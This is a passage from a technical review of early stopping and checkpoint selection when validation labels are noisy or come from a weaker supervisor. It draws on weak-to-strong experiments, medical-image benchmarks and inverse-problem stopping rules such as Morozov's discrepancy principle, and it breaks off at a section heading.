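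The neural networks' results nevertheless changed sharply where the noise stopped being class-preserving, that is, where a class's true label was no longer its most probable one. In one series, the researchers divided nine of the ten MNIST digits into groups of three. Within each group, they changed each of the first two digits' labels to the other's with probability η, and changed the third digit's label to each of the other two with probability η. At η = 1/3 the third digit is equally likely to get any of the three labels, and at higher rates each wrong label is more probable than the true one. Early stopping on noisy validation labels and on clean ones gave nearly identical results below η = 1/3 and diverged immediately above it. The same change occurred at a noise rate of 90% with uniform flips on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes.

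### Medical images and real labelling errors

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested selection on medical images, partly with errors from actual labelling. For every run they report three clean test accuracies: that of the best epoch, that of the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy, and the average of the last few epochs. These are their results for ordinary cross-entropy training:

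| Images and noise | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy accuracy | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 20% symmetric | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Tissue slides, 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue slides, 90% symmetric | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| Tissue slides, 20% image-dependent | 93.3% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| Tissue slides, 50% image-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Tissue slides, 90% image-dependent | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
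| Retinal photographs (DRTiD), real errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+), real errors | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), real errors | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

At noise rates of 20% and 50%, the chosen epoch is close to the best one and far better than the last. The image-dependent noise at 50% is a harder test than you would expect from its rate. Ma and colleagues gave each image its own flip rate, drawn at random around 50%, and chose the wrong label based on which other classes were plausible according to a trained network. The true class still gets about half the labels for any kind of image, and the wrong classes share the rest, so the noise is only just class-preserving.

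At 90% label noise, the true class gets little more than a tenth of the labels, and a wrong class that the network is likely to predict gets more. Selection using these labels fails, but a better rule would have gained little because even the best epoch performs poorly.

Results also varied with the training method. At 50% image-dependent noise on the tissue slides, T-Revision, a method that estimates how often each class is mislabeled as another, scored 74.1% at its best epoch and 63.4% at the chosen one. Small differences in these tables deserve little weight, because in several entries the chosen epoch scores higher than the best epoch, which is impossible by definition. For a method called DivideMix on blood-cell images, the chosen epoch scores more than five points higher.

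The chest X-rays are the clearest case of selection failing with real label errors. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation labels gave a model almost 9 points worse than the best epoch, and worse than training to the end. Across all eleven training methods, the chosen epoch was on average about 4 points worse than the best, and for four methods it was worse than the last epochs. An automatic system extracted the training labels from radiology reports, and the researchers treated uncertain findings as absent. Eight radiologists labelled the test images, where findings judged uncertain but likely counted as present. This consistent difference between the training and test labels may explain part of the gap, although the researchers did not test this.

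Community health workers gave the noisy labels for the DRTiD photographs, and experts agreed on the correct ones. Ordinary training lost 2 points, but Co-teaching, which trains two networks that select examples for each other, lost 11. The validation set had 400 images, so some of that could be chance.

### A test with a language model

Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, added wrong answers to the validation set only. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems, checked it every 500 steps, and kept the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the lowest validation loss. They used that checkpoint to help pick additional training data meant to protect the model's other abilities, then trained a final model.

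They then replaced 20% or 40% of the 1,000 validation answers with answers to other problems. The final model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 44.4% with the original validation set, 44.1% with 20% wrong answers and 43.3% with 40%. Its average on four tests of general ability fell a little more, from 42.5% with the original set to 41.7% with 20% wrong answers and 40.9% with 40%.

The wrong answers affected the selection. When 40% of the validation answers were wrong, only 58% of the additional training data stayed the same, so at least some of the runs must have used a different checkpoint. The final scores barely fell, but they measure a model trained after the selection, not the selected checkpoint. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so a drop of 1.1 points is about two problems. The experiment left the training answers unchanged, so it does not show whether noisy validation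 answers can be used to stop training before a student copies its supervisor's mistakes.

### Why accuracy and loss can disagree

Zhang and colleagues selected checkpoints by validation loss, but the linear relation above concerns the share of wrong predictions. They prove that if the validation loss is within ε of the true loss at every checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's true loss is at most 2ε above the best. Wrong labels can make ε large. This wouldn't change which checkpoint is chosen if wrong labels raised every checkpoint's loss by the same amount, but with cross-entropy they raise it more for confident models.

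Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a student gives to the label. A student that gives the correct class 99% has a loss of 0.01 if the label is correct and 4.6 if it is wrong. Consider two students on a two-class task with 20% of the labels flipped:

| | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Clean loss | Noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident student: always right, 99% sure | 100% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.93 |
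| Cautious student: right on 90% of inputs, 75% sure | 90% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The confident student ranks first by accuracy on both sets of labels. By loss, it ranks first on the clean labels and last on the noisy ones. Even a student that is always right would minimize its noisy loss here by giving its answers a probability of only 80%. Networks often become more confident as training goes on, so the noisy loss can start to rise while accuracy is still improving, and a stopping rule based on that loss may end training too early. Toner and Storkey monitor accuracy, so their results do not apply to validation loss.

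If the flip rate is known, a correction solves the problem on average. For two classes it is

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the given label − η × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2η)

This equals the clean loss when averaged over the random flips. But Toner and Storkey note that the result depends on how well one can estimate the flip rates, and that the approach has limited use when those rates vary between inputs.

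With squared error on numerical targets, label errors that are independent and average zero add the same amount to every student model's expected loss, so the differences between students stay the same. Accuracy is not always an option, because a programming problem has many correct solutions and comparing a student's program with one reference answer would mark most of them wrong.

### Why noisy accuracy works outside the symmetric case

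Theory explains some of the success of noisy validation sets under random flips. The small convolutional networks in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* classify every training example correctly before they memorize wrong labels, and the paper recommends using the peak in validation accuracy to find this point. If flips are equally likely in both classes, the linear relation implies that accuracy on the noisy labels peaks at the same time.

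It is harder to explain why class-dependent and image-dependent noise did so little damage in the experiments. Toner and Storkey look for an explanation in the kinds of mistakes a network makes. Suppose that for every input, 60% of the labels name the true class, 35% a similar class and 5% a distant one. At one epoch, a student predicts the true class 70% of the time, the similar class 10% and the distant class 20%. Its noisy accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 46.5%. At a later epoch, the shares are 65%, 30% and 5%, and the student's noisy accuracy is 49.8%. Selection on noisy accuracy would pick the later epoch, although its clean accuracy is 5 points lower.

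Noisy and clean accuracy can peak at different epochs only if one kind of mistake becomes more common while another becomes rarer. Toner and Storkey prove that the two accuracies peak together if all kinds of mistakes fall until the same epoch and rise afterwards. They then trained a network on three MNIST digits with unequal flip rates, and its two kinds of mistakes were rarest at epochs 5 and 6. A test with five classes of CIFAR images gave a similar result.

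This is only a partial explanation, as they acknowledge. They do not derive why the rates of a network's different mistakes should reach their lowest points together, and they checked that this happens on only two image tasks. Their proof for noise that varies between inputs is only a sketch, and it also assumes that the network is more accurate where the labels are more reliable. The condition would fail if a student gradually learned from its supervisor to call wolves dogs, because that mistake would become more common while the student's other mistakes were still becoming rarer.

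## What happens when the same supervisor labels the validation set?

Suppose a supervisor gets 80% of its yes-or-no questions right and also labels the validation set. A student that copies it exactly scores 100% on that weak validation set. Another student is right 90% of the time. Because there are only two possible answers, it matches the supervisor's label when both are right and also when both are wrong. If they never err on the same question, they disagree on 30% of the questions and the student scores 70%. If the supervisor shares all the student's mistakes, they disagree on only 10% and the student scores 90%. Selecting the highest score picks the copy in either case, and would also pick it over a student that is always right, which would score 80%.

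In general, for two classes,

weak accuracy = 1 − supervisor's error rate − student's error rate + 2 × share of inputs that both get wrong

So if a student's weak accuracy is higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, the supervisor also makes more than half of the student's mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to two checkpoints of one training run. Out of every 100 questions, the supervisor labels 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. If the student agrees with 74 of the correct labels and 4 of the wrong ones at the first checkpoint, its true accuracy is 90% and its weak accuracy is 78%. If it agrees with 78 of the correct labels and 12 of the wrong ones at the later checkpoint, its true accuracy falls to 86% and its weak accuracy rises to 90%. Each wrong label that the student learns to reproduce lowers its true accuracy by one point and raises its weak accuracy by the same amount.

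Accuracy on the weak labels can still fall during training, because a student that memorizes peculiarities of individual training examples may get worse at predicting any held-out label, right or wrong. A weak validation set can detect this overfitting, but a student also scores higher on it by copying the supervisor's errors.

### The weak loss in the two-pattern example

Squared error behaves in the same way. In the earlier two-pattern example, the supervisor adds a mistake, 0.5 e2, to the truth, e1, and the student learns the mistake much more slowly. On a large held-out set of weak labels, the squares of the parts it has yet to fit add up to

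weak validation loss = exp(−2t) + 0.25 exp(−0.02t)

| Time t | True error | Weak validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| 4.6 | 0.0006 | 0.228 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| 500 | 0.247 | 0.00001 |

Both terms keep shrinking forever, so the loss never rises and a patience rule never stops training, whatever its patience setting. On a real, noisy loss curve, the rule might stop training once the improvement between checks is smaller than the noise, but then the size of the noise determines the stopping time.

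The weak validation loss curve bends by t = 4.6, when the student has learned nearly all of e1, and from then on the loss falls by only about 0.005 per unit of time. Stopping at the bend would work well here, but the curve alone can't justify it, because the loss would be the same at every step if the supervisor were perfect and the truth were e1 + 0.5 e2. In that case, the right choice would be to train to the end.

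Li and Cai prove a result of this kind for choosing and weighting supervisors, assuming a linear student. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, which differ only in the truth. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without clean labels, any procedure must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds about whether training helped, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The theorem doesn't cover stopping times, but choosing one is difficult for the same reason.

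### The cost of stopping on weak labels

Burns and colleagues made an early measurement, using language models as supervisors, of how much performance is lost when the supervisor also labels the validation set. On their language tasks, they stopped every student based on its accuracy against held-out weak labels. They compared these students with those at the end of training and those an oracle would have picked. Oracle stopping gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and about 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels, so stopping on weak labels captured roughly a third of the possible gain. That fraction is approximate because the figures are medians over many pairs of models and tasks.

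Burns and colleagues found a smaller effect in reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They trained for one epoch without early stopping, and using the oracle stopping time instead raised PGR by about 5 points. That is still a large gain for this task, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. They also tried first fine-tuning the student on the text of the replies, ignoring the preferences. Combined with the oracle stopping time, this raised PGR to about 30 to 40%.

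The student sees each example only once in a single epoch, so repeated training on the same wrong labels can't be what lowers its accuracy. It must be learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that recurs across examples. Accuracy declined mostly when the size gap between supervisor and student was large. When the gap was small, accuracy typically rose throughout training, and the stopping time mattered little.

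Their measurements of agreement also suggest copying. Students often agreed with the supervisor noticeably more than the supervisor agreed with the truth, which for two-class tasks means that the supervisor shared most of the students' mistakes. Yet larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Perhaps the decline is steepest at large gaps because a large student has more accuracy to lose.

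In a more extreme test, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each prompt, presented as someone's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A student that copies the answer from the prompt would score 100% on a validation set labeled by the same supervisor if those prompts also included the supervisor's answers.

### A loss that discourages copying

Burns and colleagues also changed what the student trains on, by mixing each weak label with the student's own current answer:

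training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

The weak label is the supervisor's probability for "yes". The student's answer counts as 1 if the student's probability for "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set for each batch so that half the examples count as "yes", which suits the tasks because the two classes are about equally common. The weight α starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training. This is called the auxiliary confidence loss.

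Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student's current answer is "yes". In ordinary training the target is 0.3, which pulls the student towards "no". With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and with α = 0.75 it is 0.825. Once α exceeds 0.5, the target favours the student's answer however certain the supervisor is. The student therefore learns the task from the supervisor early in training and later mostly reinforces its own answers.

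With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of stopping time matter less. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the oracle stopping time beat the one chosen on weak labels by 15 points of PGR in ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

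But the confidence loss has its own setting, α, which Burns and colleagues set to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. A validation set labelled by the weak supervisor would be a poor way to choose α, because the confidence loss works largely by making the student agree less with the supervisor's mistakes. In the most successful cases, the student agreed with the truth more often than with its own training labels. Choosing α by accuracy on the weak labels would tend to reject such a student in favour of one trained with a smaller α.

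Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, checking results against clean labels many times. They held out their largest model and about half of the tasks. Their α therefore depends on clean labels from other tasks, and how well it transfers to new models has to be tested.

The research group EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. With α = 0.5, it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The group notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at about these sizes, so the result does not contradict theirs.

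### Choosing all the settings on weak labels

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested weak validation labels on the harder task of choosing the stopping time together with the other hyperparameters, the settings that an experimenter fixes before training. Their eight English datasets cover news topics, review sentiment, question types, relations between words, and the names of people and places. The weak labels came from automatic sources such as keyword rules.

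They compared five methods, all with the same pre-trained language model, RoBERTa. One was ordinary fine-tuning. The others were more elaborate: L2R gives each training example its own weight, MLC corrects labels, and BOND and COSINE let the student learn partly from its own predictions. For each method they tried three ways of choosing the settings:

- on a validation set with clean labels
- on the same validation set, labelled by the weak sources
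- without validation data, by drawing five sets of hyperparameters at random

L2R and MLC need validation data to train, so they appear only in the first two comparisons. Zhu and colleagues measured success as the relative gain over the weak labels. If the weak labels are right 70% of the time and the student is right 77% of the time, the gain is 10%.

All five methods beat the weak labels on average when the validation labels were clean, but barely did when the validation labels were weak. In the weak case, the chosen models were no better than those with random hyperparameters. The copying argument predicts a gain near zero, since a student that reproduces the weak labels perfectly has a relative gain of exactly zero.

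This is a worse outcome than Burns and colleagues found, since their stopping on weak labels at least improved on the end of training. The two experiments are hard to compare, though. Burns and colleagues chose among checkpoints of one run, while here the candidates also differed in their hyperparameters, so some may have been much better at copying than others. Random hyperparameters are also a stronger baseline than they sound, because the researchers had already picked the range they were drawn from.

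Noisy labels from several people can work better. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs et al., 2025) compared several criteria for choosing the hyperparameters of 13 training methods on 35 real datasets, with only crowdworkers' labels for validation. Some criteria combine the workers' answers into one label per example and can weight some examples more than others. Others score how well a method predicts each worker's answers. Such criteria were effective in these experiments.

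When workers in a crowd make different mistakes, their disagreements reveal which labels are doubtful, and combining their answers removes some of the errors. A single supervisor asked the same question five times will mostly repeat the same mistake. Herde and colleagues caution that even with a crowd, validation may mislead if the noise is systematic.

### Later practice

In its replication, EleutherAI kept weak early stopping. It trained students for up to three epochs and picked the checkpoint with the highest ROC AUC against held-out weak predictions. This is the chance that the student scores a random example the supervisor labeled "yes" above a random one it labeled "no", so an exact copy of the supervisor would get the best possible score. The chosen students still beat their supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Stopping on weak labels can therefore produce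 a useful student, though these results don't show how much better the oracle choice would have been. EleutherAI concluded that verifying how a model generalizes requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used EleutherAI's setup for 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks.

Other papers avoid selecting on weak labels. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) tunes its ceiling model on a validation set and trains students for two epochs with settings in line with that model's, so the weakly trained students benefit indirectly from clean labels for the same task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) fixes fine-tuning at 30 steps in one experiment, based on earlier findings that students drift back towards the supervisor's error level. *Stronger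 Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark for learning from rule-made labels, includes a small, correctly labelled validation set in its definition of the problem.

A third approach removes doubtful labels before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a supervisor answer each mathematics problem ten times and kept only the problems it answered consistently. They trained a student on these problems, had it answer the discarded ones, and added its consistent answers to the training data for a new student.

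| Supervisor and student | Test | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, consistent labels only | PGR, with the student's own answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

These improvements suggest that wrong labels caused much of the damage in ordinary training. They look smaller in plain accuracy because the supervisor and ceiling were less than six points apart. The first row, for example, corresponds to a rise from 75.2% to 81.5%. The experiment does not show how much of the damage a better stopping time could have prevented.

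Filtering also requires choosing how consistent the answers must be. Shi and colleagues found that performance first rose and then fell as they tightened this threshold. A strict filter discards hard problems, and at the strictest setting the average difficulty on MATH fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The PGR figures are peak values measured against correct answers, so someone with only weak labels would still have to find a good threshold. A supervisor can also give the same wrong answer consistently, and no threshold removes such errors.

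More recent methods have reached high PGRs on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with Qwen models. AI agents then reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours. But PGR is measured against clean labels, so these results do not show that anyone could have picked the winning method from weak labels alone.

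No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Burns and colleagues' comparison of the oracle choice with stopping on weak labels. The closest evidence comes from models that act as their own supervisors. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers each problem several times and trains as if its most common answer were correct. On DAPO, one of the training sets, its accuracy on new problems at first rose about as fast as that of a model trained on the true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the other model continued to improve. A small validation set with correct labels reliably located the peak.

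Agreement with the model's own labels would not have shown when to stop training. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked agreement and true accuracy for a small Qwen model on competition problems that were mostly too hard for it. The share of the model's answers that matched its most common answer rose toward 100% throughout training, while its true accuracy fell to zero. This is an extreme case, since nearly all the labels were wrong from the start.

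### Why artificial noise gave better results

In Toner and Storkey's image experiments, stopping on noisy labels matched stopping on clean ones in 93% of the settings. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, help explain the contrast, because they tested random flips and rule-made labels with the same kind of model. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on English news (AG-News) and film reviews (IMDB) with artificial noise, and on news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa with labels from keyword rules. Under these rules, for example, a headline that names an African country or its capital gets the label "Africa". All the figures are accuracies on clean test labels:

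| Data and share of wrong labels | Trained on clean labels | Noisy labels, trained to the end | Noisy labels, stopped on noisy validation set | Difference from stopping on clean validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% random | 94.4% | 84.5% | 92.4% | 0.1 points |
| AG-News, 70% random | 94.4% | 43.8% | 85.5% | 2.0 points |
| IMDB, 40% random | 94.0% | 65.1% | 85.9% | 1.7 points |
| Yorùbá, 33% from rules | 74.5% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 1.9 points |
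| Hausa, 50% from rules | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 1.1 points |

Early stopping hardly helped when the labels were made by rules, although in the last column the weak validation sets did about as well as those with heavy random noise. On AG-News with 70% random labels, stopping on the noisy validation set improved accuracy by over 40 points compared with training to the end. With rule-made labels, it added less than one point on Yorùbá and nothing on Hausa. Even if clean labels had been used to choose the best stopping time, the Hausa student would have been about 35 points below one trained on clean labels. A small difference between stopping on weak labels and stopping on clean ones may therefore mean only that every checkpoint has learned the supervisor's mistakes.

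The loss on individual training examples shows why. With random flips, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones when training stopped, because BERT had not yet fitted them. With rule-made labels, the losses overlapped much more, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that BERT was fitting wrong and correct labels at similar rates. A keyword rule depends on the text, so its mistakes form a pattern that the student can learn.

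Such errors also don't have to be class-preserving. In the Hausa data, the rules often labelled politics headlines as "nigeria", and wrong labels outnumbered the correct ones in that category. In the Yorùbá data, the correct label was still the most common one within each category. But that holds only on average across headlines, and the noise is not class-preserving for the individual headlines that a fixed rule gets wrong.

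Burns and colleagues separated random from learnable errors more cleanly by training linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When the students instead learned from correct labels with enough random flips to match the supervisors' error rate, they were far more accurate than those labels. In a third version, the experimenters added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

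*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for correct answers. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction of the training update, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. The paper also found that errors in the majority votes of five models were as unrelated across problems as random errors. Errors in a model's labels can therefore behave like random noise, but the error rate alone does not show when they will.

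## Can the supervisor's error rate tell us when to stop?

We can't tell from weak labels alone which ones are wrong, but someone may know roughly how many are. If people checked a supervisor's answers to earlier questions and found 80% of them correct, its error rate on new questions may well be close to 20%. Mathematicians have long used estimates of overall error to decide how closely to fit noisy measurements.

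### Stopping when noise alone could explain the misfit

An inverse problem is the task of recovering a cause from its noisy effects. In a medical scan, the cause is the tissue inside a patient and the effects are the detector readings. Some features of the tissue hardly change the readings. If a feature of size 1 changes a reading by 0.01, recovering the feature requires multiplying that change by 100, which turns a measurement error of 0.02 into an error of 2. Fitting the readings exactly therefore amplifies the noise, most of all in the features that barely affect the readings. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* that gradient descent fits these features last, so stopping early leaves out most of the amplified noise.

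Training on weak labels is a similar problem. The student's weights correspond to the cause, and the labels to its noisy effects. The patterns the student learns slowly correspond to features of the cause that barely show in those effects. The main difference is that a doctor wants to know the cause, while someone using the student usually cares only about its predictions.

Morozov's discrepancy principle dates from 1966. Training stops at the first step where

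size of the misfit ≤ C × noise level

The misfit, or residual, is the difference between the training labels and the student's predictions, and C is a safety factor slightly above 1. The reasoning is that one should approximate the data only up to the amount of noise (Jahn, 2022, *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty*).

The misfit consists of the truth the student hasn't learned and the mistakes it hasn't copied. The uncopied mistakes never exceed the noise level. So while the misfit is more than C times the noise level, the unlearned truth must be at least (C − 1) times the noise level, and continuing makes sense. Once the unlearned truth falls below that amount, the misfit is within C times the noise level and training stops. If C is 1, this margin disappears, and a tiny amount of unlearned truth can delay stopping for a long time.

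The rule uses only the training labels and the noise level, so it requires no validation set. It also doesn't require knowing how smooth the truth is, which in this theory means how much of the truth lies in patterns that the student fits quickly. If the truth is harder to learn, the misfit falls more slowly and training stops later.

### The rule in the two-pattern example

In the earlier example with two patterns, the truth e1 has an eigenvalue of 1 and the supervisor's mistake, 0.5 e2, has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The noise level is 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The squared misfit at time t is exp(−2t) + 0.25 exp(−0.02t). The table gives the stopping time for several settings.

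| Assumed noise level, squared | C | Training stops near | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (correct) | 1 | t = 2.25 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 1.1 | t = 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 (too high) | 1 | t = 0.93 | 0.155 |
| 0.10 (too low) | 1 | t = 46 | 0.034 |
| Oracle choice | – | t = 4.6 | 0.0006 |

All four students beat the supervisor, whose error is 0.25. With the correct noise level and C = 1, training stops at about half the ideal time. At the ideal time the student has already copied a little of the supervisor's mistake, so the squared misfit is 0.228, slightly below the squared noise level. The safety factor of 1.1 moves the stopping time further from the ideal and makes the error about five times as large.

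In this example, assuming too much noise does more harm than assuming too little. The student learns the truth quickly, so stopping even a little too soon leaves much of it unlearned. It copies the supervisor's mistake so slowly that training for ten times the ideal time does limited damage. Any assumed noise value between 0.17 and 0.248 keeps the true error below 0.01. The rule works despite the mistake being systematic only because the mistake lies in a pattern the student learns slowly.

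Suppose the truth's eigenvalue were 0.1 instead of 1. The ideal stopping time would rise from 4.6 to about 27, and the rule, still with C = 1 and the correct noise level, would stop near t = 14 instead of 2.25. Both times become about six times as long, so the rule adapts to the harder task with no change to its settings. The true error would be about 0.065 at t = 14, compared with 0.019 at the ideal time.

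### Random noise makes the threshold uncertain

Classical inverse-problem theory treats the noise as fixed and assumes a bound only on its total size, so its guarantees cover the worst noise of that size. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, warn that these guarantees don't carry over easily to random noise. When the errors in separate labels are independent, they partly cancel, and a good stopping time can give a much smaller error than the worst case allows, but finding that time requires a more exact threshold.

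Suppose each of n labels has an independent random error with variance σ². A student that has learned the truth exactly has an average squared misfit to the labels of about σ², so σ² is the natural threshold for stopping. But this average varies between samples of labels. For Gaussian errors, its standard deviation is σ² × √(2/n), which is about 0.045 if σ² is 1 and n is 1,000.

If the errors in one sample happen to average 0.955, training stops while about 0.045 of the misfit still comes from truth the student hasn't learned. If they average 1.045, the student has to fit noise to lower the misfit by 0.045 before training stops. On an easy task, 0.045 is large. Ordinary least squares with three inputs and 1,000 examples, for instance, has an expected error of about 0.003 at this noise level.

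Blanchard and colleagues prove that the rule's prediction error is at most a constant times the error at a well-balanced stopping time, plus a term of order σ²/√n when there are as many patterns as labels. They had shown in an earlier paper that no rule based only on the size of the misfit can avoid this extra term for spectral cut-off, a method that fits the patterns one after another.

They study the rule anyway because it saves computation. Cross-validation and similar methods compute every fit up to some maximum and then compare them. The discrepancy principle is checked during training and stops it without computing the later fits.

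Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, carry the analysis over to kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Kernel methods have fixed features, so the filters from the second section describe them exactly. Celisse and Wahl prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5exp(−u), the error at the training inputs is at most a constant times

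lowest expected error + σ²√u/√n + σ²u/n

With u = 5, the probability is about 97%. On hard tasks, where even the best stopping time gives an error that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the extra terms hardly matter and the rule works about as well as possible. When the true function is smooth, the extra terms dominate, and Celisse and Wahl call the classical rule useless in that case.

### Smoothing the misfit

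Most of the fluctuation comes from slow patterns, which contain noise but little of a smooth truth. The remedy is to give them less weight. Let r_j be the size of pattern j in the misfit and ψ_j its eigenvalue. The smoothed rule stops training when

Σ w_j r_j² ≤ (σ²/n) × Σ w_j, where w_j = ψ_j / (ψ_j + 1/T)

The weight w_j is the share of pattern j that ridge regression with penalty 1/T would fit, so slow patterns get little weight. The right-hand side is the amount that noise alone would contribute, on average, to the smoothed misfit. If all the weights were 1, this would be the ordinary rule.

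The sum of the weights is the effective dimension, N(T), roughly the number of patterns that a student fits by time T. Smoothing reduces the fluctuation from σ²√(2n)/n to at most σ²√(2N(T))/n. With 1,000 examples, σ² = 1 and an effective dimension of 20, the fluctuation falls from 0.045 to at most about 0.006.

The smoothed rule requires choosing T, the smoothing scale. Celisse and Wahl set it from a lower bound on r, the smoothness of the truth, where a larger r means that the truth lies more in the fast patterns. Knowing only that r is at least 0.5, they get optimal rates for r between 0.5 and 1.5, though the upper limit is lower if the eigenvalues fall quickly. The rule therefore still depends somewhat on knowledge of the truth's smoothness, which the discrepancy principle was supposed to do without.

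Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, found that training stops too early when T is either too small or too large. A small T gives little weight to the slower parts of the truth, so the misfit can pass the test while they are still missing. With a large T, noise from many patterns can hide the truth that remains. Their multi-scale rule applies the test at several scales and stops at the first time t for which

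Σ w_j(T) r_j(t)² ≤ (σ²/n) × Σ w_j(T) for every T in t, et, e²t, … up to n

Here e is about 2.718, and w_j(T) is the share of pattern j that the chosen training method would fit by time T. With 1,000 examples and t = 10, the scales are about 10, 27, 74, 201 and 546. If some of the truth remains to be fitted at any of these scales, training should continue.

Jahn's 2022 rule is similar but uses sharp cut-offs instead of gradual weights. It applies the discrepancy principle to the first m patterns of the data for every m, and uses the latest resulting stopping point.

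Nguyen and Mücke prove that the multi-scale rule's error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2r/(2r + b))

or faster, for every smoothness r of at least 0.5. The number b, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the effective dimension grows: N(t) is at most a constant times t^b. No method can achieve a better rate for all truths of the same smoothness. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, the error shrinks like n^(−0.8), so a hundredfold increase in examples divides it by about 40. The classical rule's extra term would shrink only by a factor of 10.

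The user doesn't have to supply r or b, but the theorem multiplies the threshold by a constant that may depend on them and on other unknown properties of the task. Nguyen and Mücke regard this as a technical matter and conjecture that the constant can be 1. The theorem also assumes that σ² is known, though they note that one can estimate it from the data without losing the guarantee.

For large datasets, the procedure replaces the kernel with M random features, which reduces the computation from about n³ operations to about nM² log n. It tries increasing values of M and stops when there are enough features for the chosen stopping time. In the paper's simulations, it usually stopped near M = d√n, where d is the number of inputs, and using more features hardly improved the test error.

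### Wide networks and two tests

The same rate holds for two-layer neural networks wide enough to be in the kernel regime, where each weight moves so little during training that the features stay almost fixed and the network behaves like a kernel method. If the constant in the proof's width condition were 1, a network with 1,000 training examples and an effective dimension of 20 would need about 260 million neurons. The result therefore describes the limit of very wide networks and gives little practical guidance on width. Like other results for fixed features, it applies only loosely to fine-tuned language models.

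Nguyen and Mücke ran their experiments on kernel models. In the synthetic test, they generated 1,000 training examples with three inputs, a linear true function and a noise variance of 1, and repeated this 200 times. Celisse and Wahl's rule tended to stop too early, and its stopping time varied more between repetitions than the multi-scale rule's. The multi-scale rule also had a lower test error.

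The real dataset gives the compressive strength of concrete samples described by eight inputs. With 800 training samples, the multi-scale rule again did better, and with random features it was also much faster to compute. These results are encouraging for ordinary measurement noise, but neither test used labels from a weaker model, and the errors in the synthetic data were independent by design.

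### Training on one example at a time

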